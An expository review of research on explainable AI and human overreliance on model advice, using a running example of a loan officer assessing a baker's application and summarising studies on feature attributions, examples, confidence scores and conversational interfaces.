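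Kaur and colleagues argue that explanations harm sensemaking if they appear before people have reflected on the model and its prediction. Of their claims, this one has the most direct consequence for design. They imagine a radiologist using software that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays and marks the areas that influenced its prediction. Some marks fall on the lungs, but others fall on features at the edge of the image that reflect how somebody took the picture. If the radiologist had first considered where the marks should be, the ones at the edge would stand out as a warning. Seeing the marks from the start makes it easier to explain them away, perhaps by supposing that the patient coughed and moved.

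The evidence for this claim is thin, consisting of Weick's theory, the radiologist's case and earlier studies in which people trusted explanations too much. The flaw in the X-ray software comes from published research, but the radiologist's reaction is hypothetical, and Kaur and colleagues say they do not claim a causal link between Weick's properties and their examples. The studies of excessive trust do not show that a later explanation would have worked better. Testing that would require showing people the same explanation at different times. The re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed comes close, but it delayed the advice rather than an explanation, and the delay did not make people better at choosing when to follow the advice.

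Data/frame theory also gives a reason to doubt that reflecting first always helps. Early facts act as anchors, so an officer who spends five minutes forming a view of the bakery may then use the panel to defend that view. An explanation can also prompt reflection. For example, "High debt relative to income" might lead the officer to look at an income figure they would otherwise have overlooked.

### Overriding a model while thinking aloud

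One of Kaur and colleagues' proposals is to display past cases with similar inputs but different outcomes. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people used something similar. (This is a different Chen from the one behind the alien example.) They asked 26 people to think aloud while deciding with a model's help. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

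Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then saw them again in a different order with the model's prediction. For eight cases, the display showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, using bars for the census data and coloured highlights for the biographies. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong in six of the 16.

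Participants described three kinds of intuition that led them to override the model. The first was a strong view of the answer. One participant said they would ignore the prediction because they were sure that truck drivers earn well. The second was a view about particular features. Participants objected when the explanation gave age too little weight or highlighted a meaningless word. The third was about the limits of AI, as when participants saw that the model had been wrong about similar people. Participants without a strong view of their own tended to study the explanation and accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong with the explanation.

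Overall accuracy on the income task was 61.1% without the model, 60.6% with feature scores and 71.1% with examples. On the biographies it was 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2%. Adding up the paper's counts for both tasks shows where the difference arose:

| | Feature scores | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 114 of 130 (88%) | 114 of 130 (88%) |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 16 of 78 (21%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |
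| Same wrong-output cases answered correctly alone | 31 of 78 (40%) | 38 of 78 (49%) |

Participants accepted correct outputs equally often whether they saw feature scores or examples, but they corrected twice as many wrong outputs with examples. When the model was wrong, participants who saw feature scores did much worse than they had alone, while those who saw examples did only slightly worse.

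Chen and colleagues draw several reasons from participants' comments. The highlights lay on top of the biography, and some participants scanned the colours instead of reading. One complained that the highlights made them "think less". The examples left people free to look at the case first, which fits Kaur and colleagues' claim about reflection, although nobody varied the timing. Feature scores also led people to judge exact weights, which they found difficult, and they sometimes rejected a correct prediction because they disagreed slightly with one weight. With examples, they only had to compare people, and they occasionally learned something from the comparison. One participant changed an answer from psychologist to teacher after recognising an organisation that also appeared in an example.

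Participants sometimes checked an output against their own knowledge and found fault with it, but followed the model anyway. In ten biography cases, people who had predicted correctly on their own switched to a wrong prediction after seeing the highlights. In four of those ten, they switched even though they disagreed with the highlights.

Most of the advantage of examples seems to have come from showing participants that the model had been wrong about similar people. In 23 cases the model had been wrong about both similar people, and in all 23 it was wrong about the new person too. Participants gave the right answer in 20 of them. In the other 55 cases where the model was wrong, people with examples corrected it 25% of the time, hardly more than the 21% for people with feature scores. The comparison is rough, because those 55 cases may have been harder. But the role of the model's past errors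 would explain why Wang and Yin, whose study Chen and colleagues discuss, found no such benefit from examples. They showed only examples that the model had got right, so participants couldn't see where it had failed on similar people.

The actual outcomes for similar people are evidence about the world as well as the model, whereas a feature score describes only the model. A bank could show the loan officer two similar past borrowers, with what the model predicted for each and whether they repaid. The bank would have to choose them from applicants it accepted, so the examples could more easily show that the model had been too lenient with people like the baker than that it had been too harsh.

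With examples, participants achieved complementary performance on these cases, where the model alone scored 62.5%. As in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, that result depends on the high share of model errors. On ordinary cases, the two models were right 80.8% and 75.4% of the time. If participants had accepted right outputs and corrected wrong ones at the same rates as in the study, they would have scored about 81% and 76% there, about the same as the models alone. The sample was small, and it was unusual in that 42% of participants considered themselves experts in machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made participants more careful. Of the 11 participants who preferred feature scores, seven had done better with examples.

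### Many outputs, and outputs that are already interpretations

A language model can answer the same question many times, so users can compare its responses to see what recurs, which response differs from the rest, and how widely they vary. They can then choose one response or combine several. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero and colleagues (2024) built displays that mark similarities and differences across many responses to one prompt, and evaluated them in a study with 24 people and in eight case studies. With the displays, participants could manage some comparisons they had thought too difficult.

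Suppose the bank asks a model for ten assessments of the bakery, and seven recommend refusal. That majority is weaker support than the officer might think, because all ten assessments came from one model reading one file. Their agreement can't expose an error they share, such as the yearly takings, which the file still gives as £9,000. The differences between the assessments may be more useful. If only the three in favour of lending mention the hospital letter, the officer can notice a cue that the other seven left out.

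More outputs also take longer to read. Russell and colleagues used a model of animal foraging to work out what an analyst should do if a new technology delivers both good and poor sources faster. They found that the analyst should drop more of the poor sources rather than read everything. This works only if the analyst can tell good sources from poor ones without much effort. With ten fluent assessments, the officer may have to read them all closely to tell which are good.

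A language model that writes a full credit report does more than a classifier. It selects the cues, fits them into a story and may reject a rival story, so the officer receives a finished frame. That frame may leave out facts that did not fit. In the Xerox project, such facts led the team to revise its form, and a summary without them gives the reader less reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

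Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry about what happens when AI offers an interpretation while people's own ideas are still vague. They cite research on groups of human analysts, who may fix on an insight that a colleague presents too early without checking its quality, and they expect the same with AI. In their example of a criminal investigation, the software joins clues into a chain by assuming the missing links, and an assertive diagram makes the chain look complete. In holiday planning, there may be no wrong answer, but they worry that the software's preferences, or a sponsor's, could displace the traveller's own. This position paper presents no data of its own, and people may not respond to an early insight from a machine as they do to one from a colleague.

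In 2007, Sieck and colleagues were less worried about analysis software. They argued that it could change the data analysts work with but could not give them an understanding, because people always interpret what they see through their own frames. That is probably still true of an officer who reads a credit report critically. The argument is less reassuring if the officer has no view of the bakery yet and gets a first one from the report.

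Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidance Towards Addressing Over-Reliance on AI in Sensemaking*, suggest that AI should show people differences and leave the interpretation to them. Their example is a student group whose members rate their own knowledge of several topics. A chart displays the ratings, and a language model analyses the group's discussions and shades each topic by how closely they match the ratings. Light shading marks a mismatch. Students can point to it to see a confidence score and supporting quotations, then decide together what it means. The design draws on an initial literature search, and Zhao and colleagues report no test with users. The model still does some of the interpreting, since it determines what counts as a mismatch and selects the quotations.

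A bank could apply the idea to the baker's file by showing the £9,000 from the form next to the £108,000 that passed through her account in a year, with no comment. An officer would need very little knowledge of bakeries to ask why the two figures differ. But the software would need the bank statements and would have to pick out this pair of numbers from the hundreds in the file.

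## Designing the interface from the user's questions

A designer choosing which two figures to put side by side has to know what officers want to find out when they see "refuse". One officer may want to know why the risk is so high, and another whether a smaller loan would lower it. These questions need different information, so some researchers have proposed starting the design from users' questions.

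### What users ask

Lim and Dey crowdsourced questions about context-aware software, which responds to its user's situation, for example by silencing a phone during a meeting. The types of questions include why the system did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if the situation changed, and how to get it to do a particular thing. In an experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, answering "why" and "why not" questions improved people's understanding and trust the most, while answering "what if" and "how to" questions did little for either. Neither study shows which answers would improve a loan officer's decisions.

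Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, began with the explanations that existing algorithms could produce and worked out which questions each could answer. They borrowed several question types from Lim and Dey, split "how to" into how to get a different prediction and how to keep the present one, and added questions about the model's data, output and performance, which made nine categories. They then asked 20 designers and user researchers at IBM what the users of their products wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product, and the remaining 24 covered other topics, such as how the system changes over time and what its terms mean. The resulting explainable AI (XAI) question bank has about 50 questions.

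The designers often ranked questions about a particular prediction highest. They also complained that the available tools could answer "why" but not "why not". One of them worked on a tool for managing sales stock. A standard method might attribute a forecast of poor sales to an item's boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have done better.

Because these questions came from designers, they may not match what users would ask. The designers reported only three "what if" and "how to" questions from users, and they repeatedly ranked the model's performance last. Liao, Pribić and colleagues later interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting events such as unplanned hospital admissions (*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, 2021). Six of the nine asked how to lower a patient's risk, and four asked about performance.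 The products differed, so the designers may have been right about their own users, but a bank would still be wise to ask its loan officers directly.

### The contrast behind a "why"

Even a plain "why" can be hard to answer. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017, not the Miller behind the question bank) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to conclude that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil, and they expect one or two causes that fit that contrast. But they usually leave the foil unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving it closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

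A loan officer who asks "Why refuse?" could have several alternatives, or foils, in mind. An officer who expected an approval wants to know what pushed the risk above 20%. One considering a smaller loan wants to know whether the amount is the problem. If halving the loan to £10,000 would reduce the estimated risk only from 31% to 29%, the reason "high debt relative to income" might mislead the second officer, because it suggests that lending less would help.

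A third officer may remember approving a café with similar debts last week and ask why this case is different. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats this as a separate kind of question, "Why P but Q?", because it compares two cases that actually happened. The software can answer it by comparing the two files, but to answer the question about a smaller loan, it has to work out what the model would have predicted.

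Knowing the foil makes the answer shorter. In Miller's example of software that classifies insects and spiders, "it has six legs" is enough to explain why the software labelled an image a beetle instead of a spider. But flies also have six legs, so that answer doesn't help someone who expected a fly. If a designer guesses the wrong foil, the user gets a true statement that doesn't answer their question, and may not notice.

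To guess the foil (the alternative the user is comparing the output with) well, a designer needs to know which actions the user can take, what the user expected, and which other cases the user has in mind. Miller notes that people are good at inferring a foil from language and tone, but a "why" button provides neither. The interface could assume the most common foil, probably approval, or let the officer choose one from a menu.

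Some people ask why something happened without having an alternative outcome, or foil, in mind. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that people also ask about plain facts out of curiosity and then need the whole chain of causes. An auditor checking how a bank scores its applicants may need the full account too.

Miller's findings mostly concern which explanations people seek and find satisfying, and people can stop looking too early once they have a satisfying reason. He also reports that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so "two missed payments" may impress the officer more than "31%", although the bank's cut-off is based on the percentage.

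### From questions to a screen

The design procedure that Liao and colleagues tried out on the hospital system has four steps. The team collects users' questions, sorts and prioritizes them, finds techniques that can answer them, and then designs and tests the display. For the bank, it makes sense to name the decision before collecting questions. The officer can refuse, approve, offer a smaller loan or ask for more documents, and an answer that could not change this choice is probably not worth showing. One of the IBM designers gave an example from supply chains. A manager can do nothing about a delivery delayed by bad weather, but a quick phone call may fix a delay with a minor cause.

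The designer should also list what officers already know, since an explanation has to build on that. They have the applicant's letter and may know the local shops, but they probably don't know which borrowers the model was trained on. The hospital team spent the first half of each interview asking clinicians how they already assessed risk and prevented admissions, before asking what they wanted to know about the AI.

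The team then asked the clinicians what questions they would have when looking at a patient's predicted risk, why they would ask them, and what a good answer would look like. The nine clinicians came up with 54 questions, between three and twelve each. All nine asked why the model had made its prediction, some to decide what to do for the patient and others to judge whether the prediction was reliable. Five asked about the training data. Those who asked about performance wanted to know such things as which patients the model worked worse for, and never mentioned standard accuracy measures.

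A question bank should include questions from several moments of use. The IBM designers reported that users tend to ask about data when they first start using a system and to ask "why" when a result surprises them.

The hospital team set its priorities by counting questions, which is quick but can miss important ones. People tend to ask about what they did not expect, so a typing error that leads to a plausible refusal may prompt no question. The bank should therefore also check past files for common errors and design the screen to make them easy to see.

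Four of the loan officer's questions might lead to these choices:

| Type | Officer's question | What to show | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is her risk so high? | The inputs that raised the estimate most, with the figures the model used | Click a figure to open the document it came from |
| Why not | Why not offer a smaller loan? | The estimated risk at several loan sizes | A menu of alternatives to compare with refusal |
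| What if | What if she takes £108,000 a year? | The new estimate beside the old one | An editable income field that keeps the original figure in view |
| How to | What would bring the risk below 20%? | The smallest changes that would be enough | A way to exclude changes that nobody can make |

The last control deals with a problem the hospital team ran into. Its first display listed the changes that would most reduce a patient's predicted risk, but these included past emergency visits and mood disorders. One clinician had already said that suggestions must be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The team stopped the algorithm from suggesting features that can't be changed and linked the others to actions a doctor could take. For example, it linked "pneumonia risk" to information about the vaccine and a way to order it.

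Even so, a change that lowers the predicted risk may not lower the real risk. If the bank's model has learned that people with fewer credit cards default less often, closing a card would improve the baker's score without making her more likely to repay.

The final step is to test how the interface affects users' decisions. The hospital team checked its design against five requirements drawn from the interviews, including one to increase clinicians' confidence in using the AI. A persuasive display could meet that requirement while leading clinicians to accept more wrong predictions. The published case includes no test of clinicians' decisions. The bank could test its new panel on past loans by counting the right outputs that officers accept and the wrong ones they correct.

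### Overviews, editable inputs and corrections

An officer with sixty files cannot read the answers to four questions about each of them. A common solution is to show an overview first and keep the details behind a click. The hospital prototype displayed the risk, its uncertainty and the main reasons, and put the facts about training data in a pop-up panel. This suited a clinician who had asked for some background on the AI, but "Just a little bit!" (Hiding the recommendation itself until the officer asks for it is a separate choice, about when advice should appear.)

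The drawback is that users have to suspect something before they click. If the takings of £9,000 are on a hidden panel, an officer who finds the refusal plausible will never see them. Anything that could reveal a serious error should be on the first screen, even if officers rarely ask about it.

Editable inputs let the officer replace £9,000 with £108,000 and see the new estimate within seconds. But if the debt ratio is a separate input and the software does not recalculate it, the model will score a combination of figures that no applicant could have. An officer who wants to approve the loan could also keep trying figures until the risk falls below 20%. The bank could discourage this by recording every change and asking for a document to support it.

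Editing an input affects only one case, but *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a way for users to correct the model itself. The system explains each prediction, and the user explains any corrections back to it. For example, someone whose mail program files messages by an irrelevant word could tell it to ignore that word. In the evaluation, this approach increased participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system.

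They aimed to personalise systems that make predictions for the user, and people usually know how they want their own mail sorted, but a loan officer does not know whether the baker will repay. If the officer told the model to ignore missed payments because this applicant had been in hospital, the model would also ignore them for applicants who simply did not pay. The bank could instead treat such corrections as suggestions and test them on past loans before changing the model.

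### Dashboard or conversation

Designers can answer users' questions on a dashboard, where users explore charts and panels, or let users ask them in a conversation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two in an experiment where 306 people each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first answered alone. They then saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time, and they could change their answers.

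One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature scores, an editable profile and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. A third got the same explanations in a conversation that they steered with buttons and menus. A fourth had the same kind of conversation, but it also directed them to the features they had named as most important to their first decision. The researchers later added a fifth group, who typed questions to an assistant that was based on the language model GPT-4 and used the same explanation tools.

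| | Advice only | Dashboard | Conversation with buttons | Conversation about own reasons | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final answers correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time in the study (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

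All four explanation interfaces made participants much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, and this effect was significantly larger with the language model than with the dashboard. The interfaces also seemed to help people accept good advice, though only the button conversation was significantly better than advice alone. These effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and every group did worse than the AI would have done alone. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, they ended up with the right answer between 42% and 55% of the time, which is about chance.

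According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the statistical tests showed no such difference. On the one objective measure of understanding, the language model group did worse than the other three explanation groups. That measure is flawed because it compared the features participants had used for their own decisions with those that mattered most to the model. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

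The dashboard and the two button-based conversations made the system seem more understandable and predictable than advice alone did. But participants did not rate the system as significantly more reliable, and their general trust in it did not clearly change. Trust ratings also did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the conversations.

He and colleagues suspect that the interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. This fits their finding that people who felt they understood the system better also tended to rely on it too much, but the experiment did not test the idea directly. Every explanation also came from the model, which may matter because even five questions would have told a participant nothing new about the applicant.

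Conversation has clearer advantages when people need to find information. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a dashboard or a chatbot based on GPT-4o, both using the same simulated factory data. In the easiest of three tasks, finding the day with the lowest consumption, chatbot users took 81 seconds on average, compared with 118 for dashboard users, and earned 93% of the available points, compared with 86%. In the hardest task, chatbot users were slower (380 seconds against 339) and scored slightly lower (47% against 50%), though chance could explain both differences. Chatbot users reported less mental effort in all three tasks, but this advantage shrank by more than half between the first and the last.

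Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard helps with harder tasks because it keeps many figures in view, while chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or go back to them. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users may have caught up through practice. A bank could combine the two, using a chatbot to find a figure and a fixed display to compare it with others.

The factory study cannot show whether conversation reduces overreliance, because the dashboard had no AI and the researchers asked managers only whether they intended to rely on the information they found. Chatbot users were no more willing than dashboard users to act on the information alone, even though they thought the work was easier.

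The loan experiment is therefore the better test of whether interactivity cures overreliance, and its results suggest that it doesn't. The software made people in the conversations view at least two kinds of explanation, so they can't have failed simply because they ignored the explanations. Directing them back to their own reasons didn't measurably help either. But most participants were laypeople who had eleven facts about each applicant and no letter or bank statements to check the model against. A loan officer who can click on "£9,000" and see the statement behind it has a better chance of catching the error, if the statement doesn't take too long to open and read.

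## Reasons, examples and confidence shown beside a prediction

The dashboard in He and colleagues' loan experiment offered five kinds of explanation at once, so the experiment can't show the effect of any one kind. Each kind is calculated differently and can lead users to make a different mistake.

### Scores for each input

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Many tools use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the model's estimate for an applicant and a reference estimate.

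Suppose the bank's model uses only missed payments and the debt ratio. The reference applicant has no missed payments and an ordinary debt ratio.

| Missed payments | Debt ratio | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| none | ordinary | 10% |
| two | ordinary | 16% |
| none | high | 18% |
| two | high (the baker) | 31% |

The gap to divide is 31 − 10 = 21 percentage points. Adding the missed payments first raises the estimate by 6 points, from 10% to 16%. Adding them after the high debt raises it by 13 points, from 18% to 31%. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

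missed payments = (6 + 13) / 2 = 9.5 points

debt ratio = (8 + 15) / 2 = 11.5 points

The scores always add up to the gap. With more inputs, the average covers every possible order. Eleven inputs make 2,048 combinations, so tools often use shortcuts or estimates.

The table shows that without the missed payments, the model would put the baker at 18%, below the 20% cut-off, and the bank would approve her. But the officer sees a bar of 9.5 points beside "two missed payments" and may subtract it from 31%. That leaves 21.5%, still above the cut-off, so the letter about the hospital stay seems to make no difference. The two inputs together add 7 points more than they would separately, and the Shapley value splits those 7 points equally between them. The bar is a correct average, but the officer wanted to know what would happen if one input changed. The scores also depend on the reference. If the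 reference were someone who had also missed two payments, the baker's missed payments would score zero.

For text, the software usually highlights the words with the highest importance scores. For images, it can colour each region by its importance score to make a heatmap. One simple way to calculate these scores is to cover a patch of the image, run the model again and record how far its output falls. If the model's output for a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray is 0.90 and covering one patch lowers it to 0.55, the patch gets an importance score of 0.35. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel.

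A heatmap shows only where the model found something. A bright area over the lung might contain both the edge of the lung, which a radiologist would look for, and a tube that doctors inserted to treat the collapse. A model that had learned to detect tubes would produce much the same heatmap as one that had learned to detect the edge, so the bright area can mislead a user about what the model found. Heatmaps made by covering one patch of the image at a time can also miss important areas. If either of two signs is enough for the model's prediction, covering one doesn't change the prediction, so both areas stay dark on the heatmap.

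Attributions can still reveal a gross flaw in a model. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) mentions an image classifier that treated snow as a sign of a husky. Finding such a flaw helps a developer repair the model, but a loan officer needs to tell whether a mostly sound model is wrong about one applicant.

### Past cases, altered cases and rules

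Software finds similar past cases by measuring the distance between applicants' data. Cau and Spano (2025) did this for a loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They put all inputs on a common scale, so that income in pounds would not outweigh age in years, and showed the three nearest applicants from the model's training data.

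The officer can conclude from this display that people like the baker don't repay only if the applicants are alike in ways that matter for repayment. The distance between them leaves out anything not on the form, such as a stay in hospital. Cau and Spano also displayed the model's predictions for the three neighbours rather than their actual outcomes, so three refusals beside a fourth show only that the model treats similar files alike. In the think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, where examples helped people correct the model, the display included the true answers.

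A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse the prediction. The two-input model has two simple ones for the baker. Without the missed payments her risk would be 18%, and with an ordinary debt ratio it would be 16%. The first shows the officer exactly what the Shapley bar obscured, but an officer who saw only the second would not learn that the hospital letter could matter. Cau and Spano therefore used a program called DiCE, which looks for several altered versions of an applicant that differ from one another.

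A rule gives conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The Anchors method, which Cau and Spano also used, might produce the rule "refuse applicants with two or more missed payments and debts above 40% of income", with a coverage of 8% and a precision of 96%. This means that 8% of applicants meet the conditions and the model refuses 96% of them. An officer could easily misread the 96% as the chance that the refusal is right, but a rule can have high precision even if the model is often wrong. Cau and Spano required a precision of at least 95% for rules about a model that was right only 83% of the time.

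If the model is simple enough, the screen can show all of it, for example as a formula with a weight for each input. Users can then work out predictions by hand and may expect to notice when one is wrong.

### Confidence and calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of 100 predictions made with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right, and of 100 made with 60% confidence, about 60. If only 75 of the first hundred are right, the model is overconfident in those cases. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

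(100/200) × |0.90 − 0.75| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.075

A calibrated score can still be useless. A model that is right 75% of the time could show 75% confidence beside every prediction and have no calibration error, but the officer would learn nothing about which files to check. Calibration can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 80% of applicants are salaried and the rest are self-employed, and the model is right for 95% of the first group but only 70% of the second. A confidence of 90% is then correct on average but much too high for a self-employed baker.

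When there are only two possible predictions, a calibrated confidence can't fall below 50%, because the other answer would then be more likely to be right. But participants in Cau and Spano's experiment saw figures as low as 9%. The researchers had converted a measure of the model's uncertainty into a scale from 0 to 100, so 9% was not a chance of being right, though a user could easily take it for one. They checked the calibration of the model's underlying probabilities, which had an error of 0.058, but not that of the score on the screen.

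### A visible formula and a flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the formula used two facts about the apartment or eight. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference between groups came from the presentation.

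People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they were also more confident in its predictions than people whose eight-fact model had its formula hidden. But they didn't follow the model any more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

To test whether people notice errors, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the price far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The finding held in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to ordinary American levels.

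Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning led people to depart further from the inflated price. Showing the formula did measurable harm, as before, but only among participants who were not warned.

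The formula did no measurable harm in the third experiment either. People in that experiment priced every apartment before they saw the model, which may have made them look harder at each one. The researchers had also stopped asking them to guess the model's prediction. In the earlier experiments, making that guess may have fixed the inflated price in people's minds. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the third experiment can't show which one mattered.

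These were laypeople using a simple formula, and the errors were extreme. The warning is still promising for the bank because it directs attention to the file. Software could flag any business whose rent exceeds its takings without using any information about how the model works.

### Confidence against explanations

Zhang and colleagues at IBM (a different team from the one that studied long sessions) compared confidence scores with feature attributions. In their first experiment, 72 people predicted incomes from census data, the same task as in the think-aloud study. Participants gave their own answer and then chose whether to use the model's. The researchers told half the participants how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

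Participants who saw the model's confidence score used its answer more often when confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the score used the answer about equally often at every confidence level. Participants shown the score had learned when to follow the model, but their final answers were not measurably more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues think this was because people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. If the model were right on 55% of its least certain cases and a person on 52%, someone who rejected the model's answers there would have correctly identified the doubtful ones but would lose three right answers in every hundred. A low confidence score is useful only to a person who has something better to rely on, such as the baker's letter.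 Half of the participants had a fact that their model lacked, the person's marital status, but leaving it out had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

The second experiment replaced the confidence figure with Shapley bars. The researchers expected that no bar would stand out when the model was unsure, which would make people more careful. Participants followed uncertain and confident predictions about equally often, and their accuracy did not improve. But each group had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

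*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a surprising result from earlier research, in which overstating a model's confidence improved people's accuracy. This could happen if people too rarely follow a model that is more accurate than they are, because overstated confidence leads them to accept more of its right answers. Overstated confidence would be harmful if the model got worse.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a weakness in earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. The model was usually much more accurate than the participants, and more accurate alone than the two were together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. Any display that made people accept more of the model's outputs would therefore have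 raised their accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the test questions. Some explanations came from software and others from human experts.

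People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that participants answering the law school questions lost most by choosing the wrong ones on which to follow the AI.

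In a pilot with beer reviews, people were less inclined to follow wrong recommendations when the words supporting both the positive and negative verdicts were highlighted than when only the words supporting the AI's verdict were. With only the positive words highlighted, a reader could stop before reaching a negative ending. The researchers then built a display that explained the alternative verdict only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve final accuracy.

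### Four kinds of explanation for the same loans

Cau and Spano's loan experiment compared more kinds of explanation on one task. They divided 288 people into six groups. One had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four saw the same information plus one kind of explanation: similar cases, Shapley bars, a rule or counterfactuals. Everyone decided eight practice applications, learning the true answer after each, and then eight more without feedback.

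Counterfactuals raised the odds of a right decision by about 48% (p = .0149) and feature scores by about 40% (p = .0349). These estimates are almost the same size, and neither met the researchers' preset threshold of .01, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that counterfactuals improved accuracy and feature scores did not. An unplanned follow-up analysis gives a better reason for interest in counterfactuals, since people who saw them seemed somewhat better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions, however, so a repeat study would need to include more of them. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores.

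The paper's figures for each application show a clearer problem with confidence:

| AI's confidence | AI's prediction | Applications | Average share of participants who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | right | 2 | 88% |
| High | wrong | 2 | 79% |
| Low | right | 3 | 57% |
| Low | wrong | 1 | 72% |

The AI was right on three of the four applications where it showed low confidence but only two of the four where it showed high confidence, because the researchers had chosen the applications to include enough errors. Participants followed wrong predictions made with high confidence more often than right ones made with low confidence. Eight rounds of feedback on practice applications with the same mix were not enough to teach them to ignore the confidence score.

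The confidence score may not fully explain this result, however. An application that a model predicts with high confidence may also look clear-cut to a person, and no group saw the prediction without the score. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence that the score itself changes behaviour, because they showed it to only some participants.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined part of these data with data from a study of job applications, for a total of 242 people. They compared feature scores for a single case with explanations meant to describe the model more generally, which they called "model-centric". In the loan data, though, the "model-centric" explanation was an Anchors rule, which the software works out for one applicant at a time.

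When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds of a right decision, and feature scores raised them by 46%. But in those cases deciding correctly meant accepting the recommendation, so a display that made people accept every recommendation would have done even better.

The paper also reports that, when the AI was wrong and unsure, showing feature scores reduced overreliance from 28% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, but increased it from 17% to 24% among those who enjoy it more. These figures do not match the paper's regression, which implies a fall from about 81% to 62% and a rise from about 67% to 80%. The directions agree, but the finding is based on only 133 decisions and was barely significant (p = .041). It would be a poor basis for giving officers different screens according to their personalities.

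### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, in standard deviations. If officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points.

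On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This loss was clearest in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the estimate was a gain of 0.19, but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

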